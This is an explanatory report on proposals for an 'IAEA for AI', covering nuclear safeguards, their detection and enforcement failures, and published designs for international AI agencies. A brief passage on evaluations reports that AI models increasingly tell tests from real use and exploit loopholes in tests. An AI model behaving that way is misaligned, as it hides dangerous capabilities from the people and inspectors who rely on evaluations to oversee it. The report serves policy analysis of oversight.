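# An International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and the case for specific oversight over general ethics codes

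## What is an "IAEA for AI", and what is it meant to add to ethics codes?

An "IAEA for AI" is a proposed international body that would use reports and inspections to check whether states and companies keep to agreed limits on developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed versions of the idea since the 2010s, and governments have begun to take it up. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI systems and for a possible international oversight body.

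Much of the published guidance on AI consists of ethics codes issued by research institutes, companies and governments. These codes set out general principles and are normally voluntary, with no body to enforce them. An agency modeled on the IAEA would add rules specific enough that a violation could be proven, and outside inspectors with the right to check compliance.

### The agency behind the name

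The IAEA was created on 29 July 1957, when its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force. Eighteen states had to ratify it first, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the full text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The agency therefore could not start without the support of some of the leading nuclear countries.

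An agreement of November 1957, which the IAEA published in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), describes the agency as an "autonomous international organization" that works under the "aegis" of the United Nations (UN). The IAEA has its own members, budget and governing bodies, but it reports every year to the UN General Assembly and must tell the Security Council about any state that breaks its safeguards obligations.

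Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets annually. The smaller Board of Governors runs the agency between sessions. The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), and states have argued over its seats since before the agency existed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 seats now go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that the General Conference fills the other 22 by election, taking regional balance into account. No governor has a veto. An AI agency would face the same dispute over how much extra weight to give the few countries that lead the field.

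Article II of the Statute gives the IAEA a dual mandate. It must promote atomic energy, to speed up and increase the technology's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" around the world. It must also ensure, so far as it can, that the help it provides or supervises does not serve any military purpose. The promotional task makes countries more willing to accept inspections. A country with no reactors gains little by letting foreign inspectors in, but it may gain a good deal from training, materials and technical advice. Wasil and colleagues found a similar trade at the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, and they suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology.

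The IAEA can report a breach but has little power to punish it. Inspectors report the breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, Article XII allows the Board to cut off assistance and ask for materials and equipment back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. These measures hurt only a state that wants something from the agency. Sanctions and military action are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them.

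The IAEA's Statute contains no general ban on nuclear weapons. The agency applies safeguards to projects it assists, and otherwise only where states ask for them. The broad duty to accept inspection comes from other treaties, above all the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which now accounts for most of the agency's safeguards agreements. According to an IAEA brochure on safeguards, states without nuclear weapons promise under the NPT not to acquire them and to place all their nuclear material under inspection. The NPT took effect in 1970, when the agency was already thirteen years old. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are therefore asking for both an inspectorate and a treaty whose terms it can check, and the treaty may be harder to get.

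Researchers use the phrase "IAEA for AI" loosely, but the proposals share the idea of an international body that sets safeguards for a technology, checks compliance through reports and inspections, and usually also promotes beneficial use. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Supporters want to borrow IAEA functions ranging from setting standards and carrying out safeguards to technical research and promoting safe use. Most of the analyses also stress the model's limits, including that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

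### What the main terms mean

Safeguards, in nuclear usage, are the reports, measurements and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. By extension the word covers similar measures for AI. (AI companies also use "safeguards" for protections they build into their own products, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, which is a separate meaning.)

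Verification means confirming that a party is keeping a commitment, using evidence the party does not fully control. The IAEA compares its accounting work to a bank audit. An inspector checks a facility's books against the state's reports, then confirms that the material is physically there, because matching records alone would not show that it is.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Hatz instead uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. Today's frontier models are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about a rash.

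Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. It is potentially useful to inspectors because large amounts of it require specialised chips, which are kept in buildings that inspectors can visit.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it is less dependable than a scale or a radiation detector. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

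### One training run, four instruments

Suppose a company is about to train its most capable model yet and plans to let its existing AI systems do much of the research. Four kinds of instrument might apply to that decision.

An ethics code might include the principle that an AI model should benefit humanity. A company's managers can sincerely agree with that principle and start a training run the same afternoon, whether or not they should have waited. The principle may affect their internal debates, and it gives critics a phrase to cite against them later, but an outsider would struggle to identify when they broke it.

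A sector regulator, such as a medicines or aviation authority, wants to know where people will use the model. If a hospital plans to read scans with it, the medical regulator can demand evidence that the model reads them safely, and can refuse permission. These powers are real but narrow in scope. While the model is still in training and no hospital has asked to use it, the medical regulator may have nothing to examine.

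That limit reflects one side of a wider dispute, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences and technical standards. The other side replies that rules on models place the burden on developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology as they see fit. Carnegie finds serious objections to both approaches, and warns that rules on use can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

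Oversight of a line of work starts from the technique. A line of work is a technical research direction or capability that people can describe, track and oversee separately, whatever products it ends up in. The relevant one here is automated AI research. An overseer would ask how much of the research the company's AI systems now do, how fast that share is growing and how closely people supervise the systems. The worry behind those questions is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

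*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), shows what such oversight could look like. Every quarter, developers would file confidential disclosures with the US federal government on the automation of their research, based on metrics that an auditor can check. They would report any material change within four business days. ARI considers this capability the most likely to make AI development outpace any fixed schedule for reviewing standards. Officials could learn from the filings whether AI research is being automated and how quickly, though not whether a new model benefits humanity.

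Inspectors from an international agency would check whether a company, and the state where it operates, had kept to a limit that states had already agreed on, perhaps a cap on the compute used in a single training run. They would not need to judge the model's merits. A national overseer answers to one government, which may badly want its own company to win, whereas an international inspector's job is to give other governments a reason to believe what they are told about compliance.

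Real arrangements do not always fit one of these descriptions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025. These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. They can be far more specific than an ethics code, but the company still writes the rules itself. Most such initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

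### Two claims and the link between them

Proponents of an "IAEA for AI" argue that advanced AI needs an international inspecting body because states will hold back from a valuable technology only if they can see that their rivals are holding back too. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that arms control for AI is bound to fail unless someone can check that states keep their promises, as nuclear disarmament would fail without such checks.

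The history of the Biological Weapons Convention offers some support for inspections. The convention has no formal inspection process, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. This is good evidence that serious cheating can go undetected under a ban without inspectors, but weaker evidence that inspectors would have found the laboratories. The same history is also a warning for AI, because the United States rejected one proposed method of verification for fear of exposing proprietary information, and AI companies have a lot of proprietary information to protect.

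The case for an agency requires both a need for one and something its inspectors can inspect. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are wrong, an agency could exist and still have little to report to the Security Council.

A separate claim is that the general principles in ethics codes need to be complemented by specific oversight and measurement of progress. Nobody has to discard the principles, which help people judge cases that no written rule covers. But they are little help in recognizing when a technique has gone from a curiosity to a hazard. That requires somebody to name the technique, decide what would count as progress in it, and keep measuring.

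Both claims require rules precise enough for an inspector to check. The IAEA's Statute contains both general and precise language. Under Article III, the agency must use its resources for "the greatest possible general benefit in all areas of the world". That aim would fit in an AI ethics code, but no inspector could measure it at a reactor. Article XX defines the materials of most concern by isotope, as plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, all of which an inspector can weigh and analyse. Under the same article, the Board can add other fissionable materials to the list without a new treaty.

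Proposals for AI arms control have moved the same way. Hatz finds that, because broad bans and software are hard to verify, the proposals often target specific, well-defined capabilities that rival states would want to limit and could check.

However, a company could obey a narrow rule while the danger it was meant to limit grew. Bengio and colleagues note that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more compute while it works out an answer. A ceiling on training compute would miss some of these gains. This is one reason to ask for measured progress alongside specific rules. Without it, inspectors might go on certifying compliance with a limit that no longer mattered.

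Even so, a person can support an international agency or specific oversight without supporting both. ARI's disclosures would put a single line of work under close watch without an international body, and someone might think such national oversight is enough, or is all that rival powers will ever accept. Another person might want a treaty that caps training compute, enforced by inspectors, but see no use in tracking separate lines of research. Such a cap is precise, but it applies to every large training run regardless of the technique. The disagreement over an agency is largely about whether governments can trust one another to supervise their own companies, while the disagreement over specific oversight is about whether anyone can define a line of AI research clearly enough, and for long enough, to measure it.

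## How do nuclear safeguards work, and how well have they worked?

In 1946, a year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, governments first argued over whether they could trust one another with nuclear technology. That June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it refused to give up its veto. The Baruch Plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

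President Eisenhower proposed something much smaller in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Parts of this plan survive in the IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*. Article IX lets members deposit material with the agency and requires the agency to spread out its stores so that no country or region holds a large amount. In practice, states mostly bought their fuel from one another, and inspection became the agency's best-known job.

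The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the inspectors far more to do. Countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to negotiate towards disarmament. The five still have their weapons, which remains a grievance among the other members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not admit it.

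### Who has to let inspectors in

A country without nuclear weapons normally signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers make voluntary offers instead, giving the IAEA a list of civilian facilities that excludes their weapons plants, and the agency picks a few to inspect. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only particular sites and materials. Most inspections therefore take place in countries without nuclear weapons.

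A comprehensive agreement gives inspectors routine access mainly to places where the state says it keeps nuclear material. A state can also adopt the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that the IAEA's Board approved as a model in 1997. The state must then describe its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel and its factories for items such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. It must also let inspectors visit other locations at short notice, often a day, and wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium or plutonium.

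In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared, which leaves open whether the state had an undeclared plant. A few countries with little or no nuclear material still use an old, simplified arrangement. It gives inspectors so few rights that the IAEA has stopped drawing any conclusion about those countries.

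### From a declaration to the Security Council

*Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, quotes the purpose of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The IAEA has set numbers for both "timely" and "significant". A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste: 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. What counts as timely depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

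Safeguards begin when a state declares its nuclear material and the design of each facility. Under the original rule, a state could wait to submit a design until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived, when the plant might be almost finished. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that a later version of the rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. Early notice gives inspectors time to plan where to put their instruments, and it makes any unannounced building suspicious in itself.

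Operators then divide each facility into zones and record any nuclear material that enters, leaves or changes form in each one. A national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

Inspectors visit to compare the plant's books with those reports and to measure a sample of the material there. They read the serial numbers on fuel assemblies, weigh containers, point radiation detectors at them and send small samples to a laboratory. They also walk through the plant with its drawings, looking for pipes or rooms that shouldn't be there. Before they leave, they put seals on stored containers and check the cameras. A seal shows the next inspector whether somebody has opened the container, though it can't prevent theft. Inspectors call the unbroken record from seals and cameras "continuity of knowledge". As long as it lasts, they don't have to measure everything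 again on every visit.

Analysts in Vienna compare the declarations and inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from governments. In February 2026, for example, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, because only an inspector could find out whether the uranium was still there.

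If the agency cannot settle a question with the state, the question goes to the Board of Governors, which decides most matters by a simple majority of the governors who vote. If the Board then refers the case to the Security Council, any permanent member can still block action with the veto that Baruch wanted to set aside.

### What the accounts can miss

The central sum in nuclear accounting is simple. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula, which in plain words is:

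Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

At an ordinary power reactor, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Any other figure points to a mistake or a theft. Material is harder to account for at plants that handle it in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, because some of it sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly off. The department's entry describes a figure other than zero as normal at these plants.

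A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Such a plant might start the year with 500 kg of plutonium in stock, take in 8,000 kg, ship 7,900 kg, and measure 585 kg at the final stocktake. It should have 600 kg left, so 15 kg are missing, almost two significant quantities. But if the plant's measurements have an overall error of 1% of the 8,000 kg handled, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 15 kg could therefore be stolen plutonium, enough for a bomb, or just measurement error.

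The accounts are a weak check on their own. If the 80 kg is treated as the standard deviation of normally distributed errors, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one balance out of twenty, they can sound the alarm only when the apparent shortfall exceeds about 132 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has been stolen. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

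Instruments with an error of 0.1% would reduce the uncertainty to 8 kg. Taking stock every month would also help, because only about 667 kg would pass through between stocktakes, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But a thief could take a little each month. And a scale that reads high in January will probably still read high in June, so the monthly errors can add up to something close to the original 80 kg by the end of the year.

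For this reason the IAEA uses cameras, seals and inspectors alongside the accounts. A camera on the only hatch through which a container could leave works equally well whether the plant handles 80 kg or 8,000 kg. An AI agency would have a worse accounting problem if it could not find anything as countable as plutonium. All these methods, however, work only at places the inspectors know about.

### Programmes that inspectors did not find

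President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Safeguards probably deserve some of the credit, but American security guarantees, the cost of a bomb and a lack of interest in having one also kept many countries from building one, and nobody can count the programmes that fear of inspectors prevented. Individual cases are more informative, as long as two kinds of failure are kept separate. Safeguards can fail at detection, when inspectors do not know that a state is cheating, or at enforcement, when they report the cheating publicly but the state is not stopped.

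The clearest failure of detection was in Iraq before 1991. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material and correctly found the accounts in order. But Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting. They learned the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave IAEA teams the right to go almost anywhere and dismantle what they found.

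Under the reforms that followed, inspectors had to judge whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The reforms also introduced early design information, environmental sampling, wider use of satellite images and finally the Additional Protocol. Iraq was also a test of the improved methods. In March 2003, after about three months of renewed inspections, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

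The reforms could do little in a country that did not accept them. Wasil and colleagues' case study of the agency recounts how the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. IAEA inspectors were good at working out what a suspicious site was for once someone had told them where to look, and after the disclosure they went in and established that Iran had broken its obligations.

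Syria came closer to success. The IAEA learned of a reactor in the eastern desert only after Israel bombed it in 2007, when by Israel's account it was nearly complete. Syria cleared the ruins and refused to explain them. The Board found Syria in breach in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, where Russia and China opposed action and none was taken. After Bashar al-Assad was overthrown in 2024, the new authorities agreed to cooperate. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency judged it "very likely" that the building had been a reactor, and found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal in the country, most of it already made into fuel rods. The article also reports that in September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach.

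Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, cited this outcome as proof that the agency can move a problem "from the column of concerning issues to the column of normalcy", according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The agency did keep the case open when dropping it would have been easier. But Israel stopped the reactor by bombing it, and the answers came because Syria's government changed. Some answers are still missing, and Farrey (2026), in *Syria*, the British statement to the Board, asked for further work on where the material had come from.

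South Africa's case shows how much inspectors can establish when a government cooperates. The country built six nuclear weapons in secret, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted the programme two years later. Inspectors then had to check that none of the enriched uranium from more than a decade of production was missing. They used the plants' operating records to work out how much the plants should have made, and compared the result with the existing stock. They found nothing to suggest that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. The government had opened its records and let inspectors go where they asked. If it had been hostile, they would have suspected that gaps in the records concealed a bomb.

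### Cheating that inspectors reported and governments did not stop

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times over several years, and American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, a seldom-used procedure that lets inspectors go beyond declared locations. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

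The inspectors had caught the lie within months, starting from a quantity that would fit in a teacup, but responding to it was up to governments. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production for eight years, with inspectors watching. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test. The agency now monitors North Korea from outside the country. According to UN News (2025), Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that the reactor at Yongbyon was probably still running and that North Korea had probably begun to extract plutonium again.

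Chemical weapons inspectors have had a similar experience, though with wider legal powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modeled on the IAEA, polices a treaty that took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. According to Wasil and colleagues, it conducts routine inspections, investigates alleged attacks, supervises the destruction of stockpiles, and can carry out a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violation in any member state. The treaty bans chemical weapons for everyone, whereas the NPT gives five countries special privileges. Syria still used chemical weapons and did not comply with the inspections. The OPCW punished it by taking away certain rights and privileges within the organization.

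A state can also end inspections over an unrelated dispute. Under New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, each country inspected the other's weapons without an agency in between. Russia halted the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the next year. Wasil and colleagues note that President Putin's main stated reason was Western support for Ukraine.

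### Iran, from the 2015 deal to November 2026

Iran has tested the system's monitoring and enforcement. After the disclosures of 2002, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and admit extensive monitoring in return for the lifting of sanctions. IAEA inspections initially confirmed that Iran was complying, according to Wasil and colleagues. The United States still withdrew in 2018. The Trump administration argued that the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles, and some critics doubted that inspectors would catch secret work. The United States reimposed its sanctions, and Iran began to break the deal's limits.

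In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that make its centrifuges. Five years later the IAEA could not estimate how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors had lost track of them four years before Iran's nuclear sites were bombed. This is a serious gap, because a country needs centrifuges to enrich uranium in secret.

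On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because it had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, and in September he signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement ten weeks later, when the Board passed another critical resolution in November (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

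By then the Security Council's old sanctions had returned. The 2015 deal included a "snapback", under which the sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them off. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions could veto that vote, so the others could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, over the objections of Russia and China, and the US government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Board treated the earlier resolutions as back in effect. The snapback is the best answer so far to the veto problem that defeated Baruch, but it did not get any inspectors back into the bombed sites.

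The agency is most worried about Iran's uranium. It estimates that when the war began Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. The Associated Press reported Grossi's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, adding that this did not mean Iran had one. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, a short technical step from 60%. Nobody outside Iran can now say how much of the stock survives or where it is.

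Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about in June 2025. They were due to visit on the day the bombing started, and Iran has since told the agency that the plant was attacked too. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*. In it, the Board stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons, but did not decide when to send the Security Council its formal report on the breach.

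Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that in October Grossi urged Iran, at the Security Council, to grant immediate access.

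Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learns confidential. The agency's Statute already forbids staff to disclose such secrets. But Iran's nuclear sites have twice been bombed, so it has an obvious reason to fear revealing where its uranium is. Iran can also point to resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference, which state that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law.

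The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered at the Board on 19 November that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and that Iran was "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack for as long as the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes (*Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

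Both sides have a case, but the result cannot be blamed on poor detection. The inspectors had measured nearly all of the most dangerous uranium before the war, and they have since told governments exactly what they no longer know. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the monitoring. If inspectors return, they will have a figure for the stock in June 2025 but no record of anything moved since, so they will have to find and measure the current stock themselves.

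## What kinds of international AI agency have been proposed?

Published designs for an international AI agency differ in what the agency would inspect and what a state would gain by joining. They range from a body that reviews how well governments regulate their own companies to a treaty organization with inspectors in almost every large data centre in the world.

### From a register of laboratories to an "IAEA for AI"

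Chidambaram (2017), in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a UN body with which every AI laboratory and company would register its facilities, staff and research aims. A laboratory whose new method surpassed human intelligence, even at one narrow task, would have to notify the body, and could publish the result or release the code only after the body had weighed the risks and approved. Chidambaram wanted to combine features of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with those of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, and to fund the body through a tax on companies whose AI replaced workers.

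The plan depended on laboratories to report themselves. Chidambaram conceded that registration might not stop an offender, but thought it would make laboratories hesitate and leave investigators a record to follow. The trigger for approval was also far too broad. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and a body that had to approve every new method of that kind would soon have had a backlog.

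*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a more gradual plan. Governments would create an International AI Organization by treaty, use it at first as a forum for debate, and let it regulate more as support grew. The paper concludes that a regulator would eventually need binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman modeled his proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the IAEA.

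The idea reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May, the company's leaders published a short post, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that projects above some level of capability or compute would probably need oversight from an international authority like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. In June, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported an agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts the Pope among the other supporters and complains that nobody offered a substantive design at the time.

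Some researchers doubted that the UN should run such an agency. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, pointed out that a few companies, mostly American, held most of the safety expertise and computing power, so UN officials would struggle to regulate the technology directly. Hausenloy and Dennis wanted the UN to build agreement on norms, expose companies' safety plans to international scrutiny and argue for a halt to dangerous research.

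### The calls of 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to Kalak (2026), he proposed an organization similar to the IAEA to coordinate risk assessment and openness about powerful AI systems. He also warned that leaving the technology to one company or country could end in disaster.

In May OpenAI expressed support for a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI. Those tasks are much milder than the inspections and limits on deployment in OpenAI's 2023 post. Governments could probably agree on them sooner, but they could not use a forum for sharing information to find out whether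 other governments were cheating. China would also have to accept a body led by its main rival.

Politicians have used the nuclear comparison more loosely. In September Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, called for countries to regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, but she did not describe an agency. She told the news agency AFP that the United States and China had to reach a deal on AI and should stop competing (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

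Guterres was more specific in November. He told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wants the framework within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to build it.

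### Eight jobs and four institutions

Much of the design work dates from 2023. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed eight jobs that an international body might do, from safety research to control over chips, and grouped these jobs into four possible institutions. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies that such institutions would oversee.

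A Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists assess published research for governments. The Commission would not carry out inspections, but states that agree about a danger are more likely to agree on a limit. One recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Because far less research existed on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and the models were changing quickly, Ho and colleagues thought a smaller, less formal panel might work better.

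A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that could not afford their own. It would be based partly on Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel. Its role would correspond to the promotional half of the IAEA's dual mandate. However, countries or others that receive a capable general-purpose model can also misuse it.

An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together, as the CERN laboratory does for particle physics, and give them compute and advanced models to study. Companies might refuse to share their models, though, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

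Belfield suggests a much larger joint laboratory, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at secure sites. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need a 5-gigawatt data centre, after a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could afford that alone. A single project would give inspectors fewer sites to watch, but rival powers would have good reason to see it as an attempt to beat them.

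The Advanced AI Governance Organization is the closest of the four to an "IAEA for AI". It would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had done so. In the mildest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter version would examine each country's rules and sometimes its enforcement, and the strictest would send inspectors into data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to be harder to reach as the checks become more intrusive.

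### Certifying countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets aviation standards and examines whether governments enforce them. A country that neglects the standards can lose business abroad, because other countries may close their airspace to its planes. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, works similarly. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

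Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would apply this method to AI. Their International AI Organization would certify that a country's system of oversight met international standards, but would not certify companies or individual AI projects. As a sanction, members could ban imports of any goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, GovAI's summary of the plan, suggests that such bans would matter because AI supply chains already cross many borders.

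An international body could examine national regulators, who would deal with companies and their trade secrets. The main attraction is that foreign inspectors would not have to enter a company's data centre. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that the body could be an independent organization outside the UN, with or without governments as members.

The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can see where a plane took off, but they cannot tell from a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to write the braking software. The exporter would have to keep records of the AI its suppliers used, and somebody would have to check those records. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so an army could train a dangerous model without putting its country's certificate at risk.

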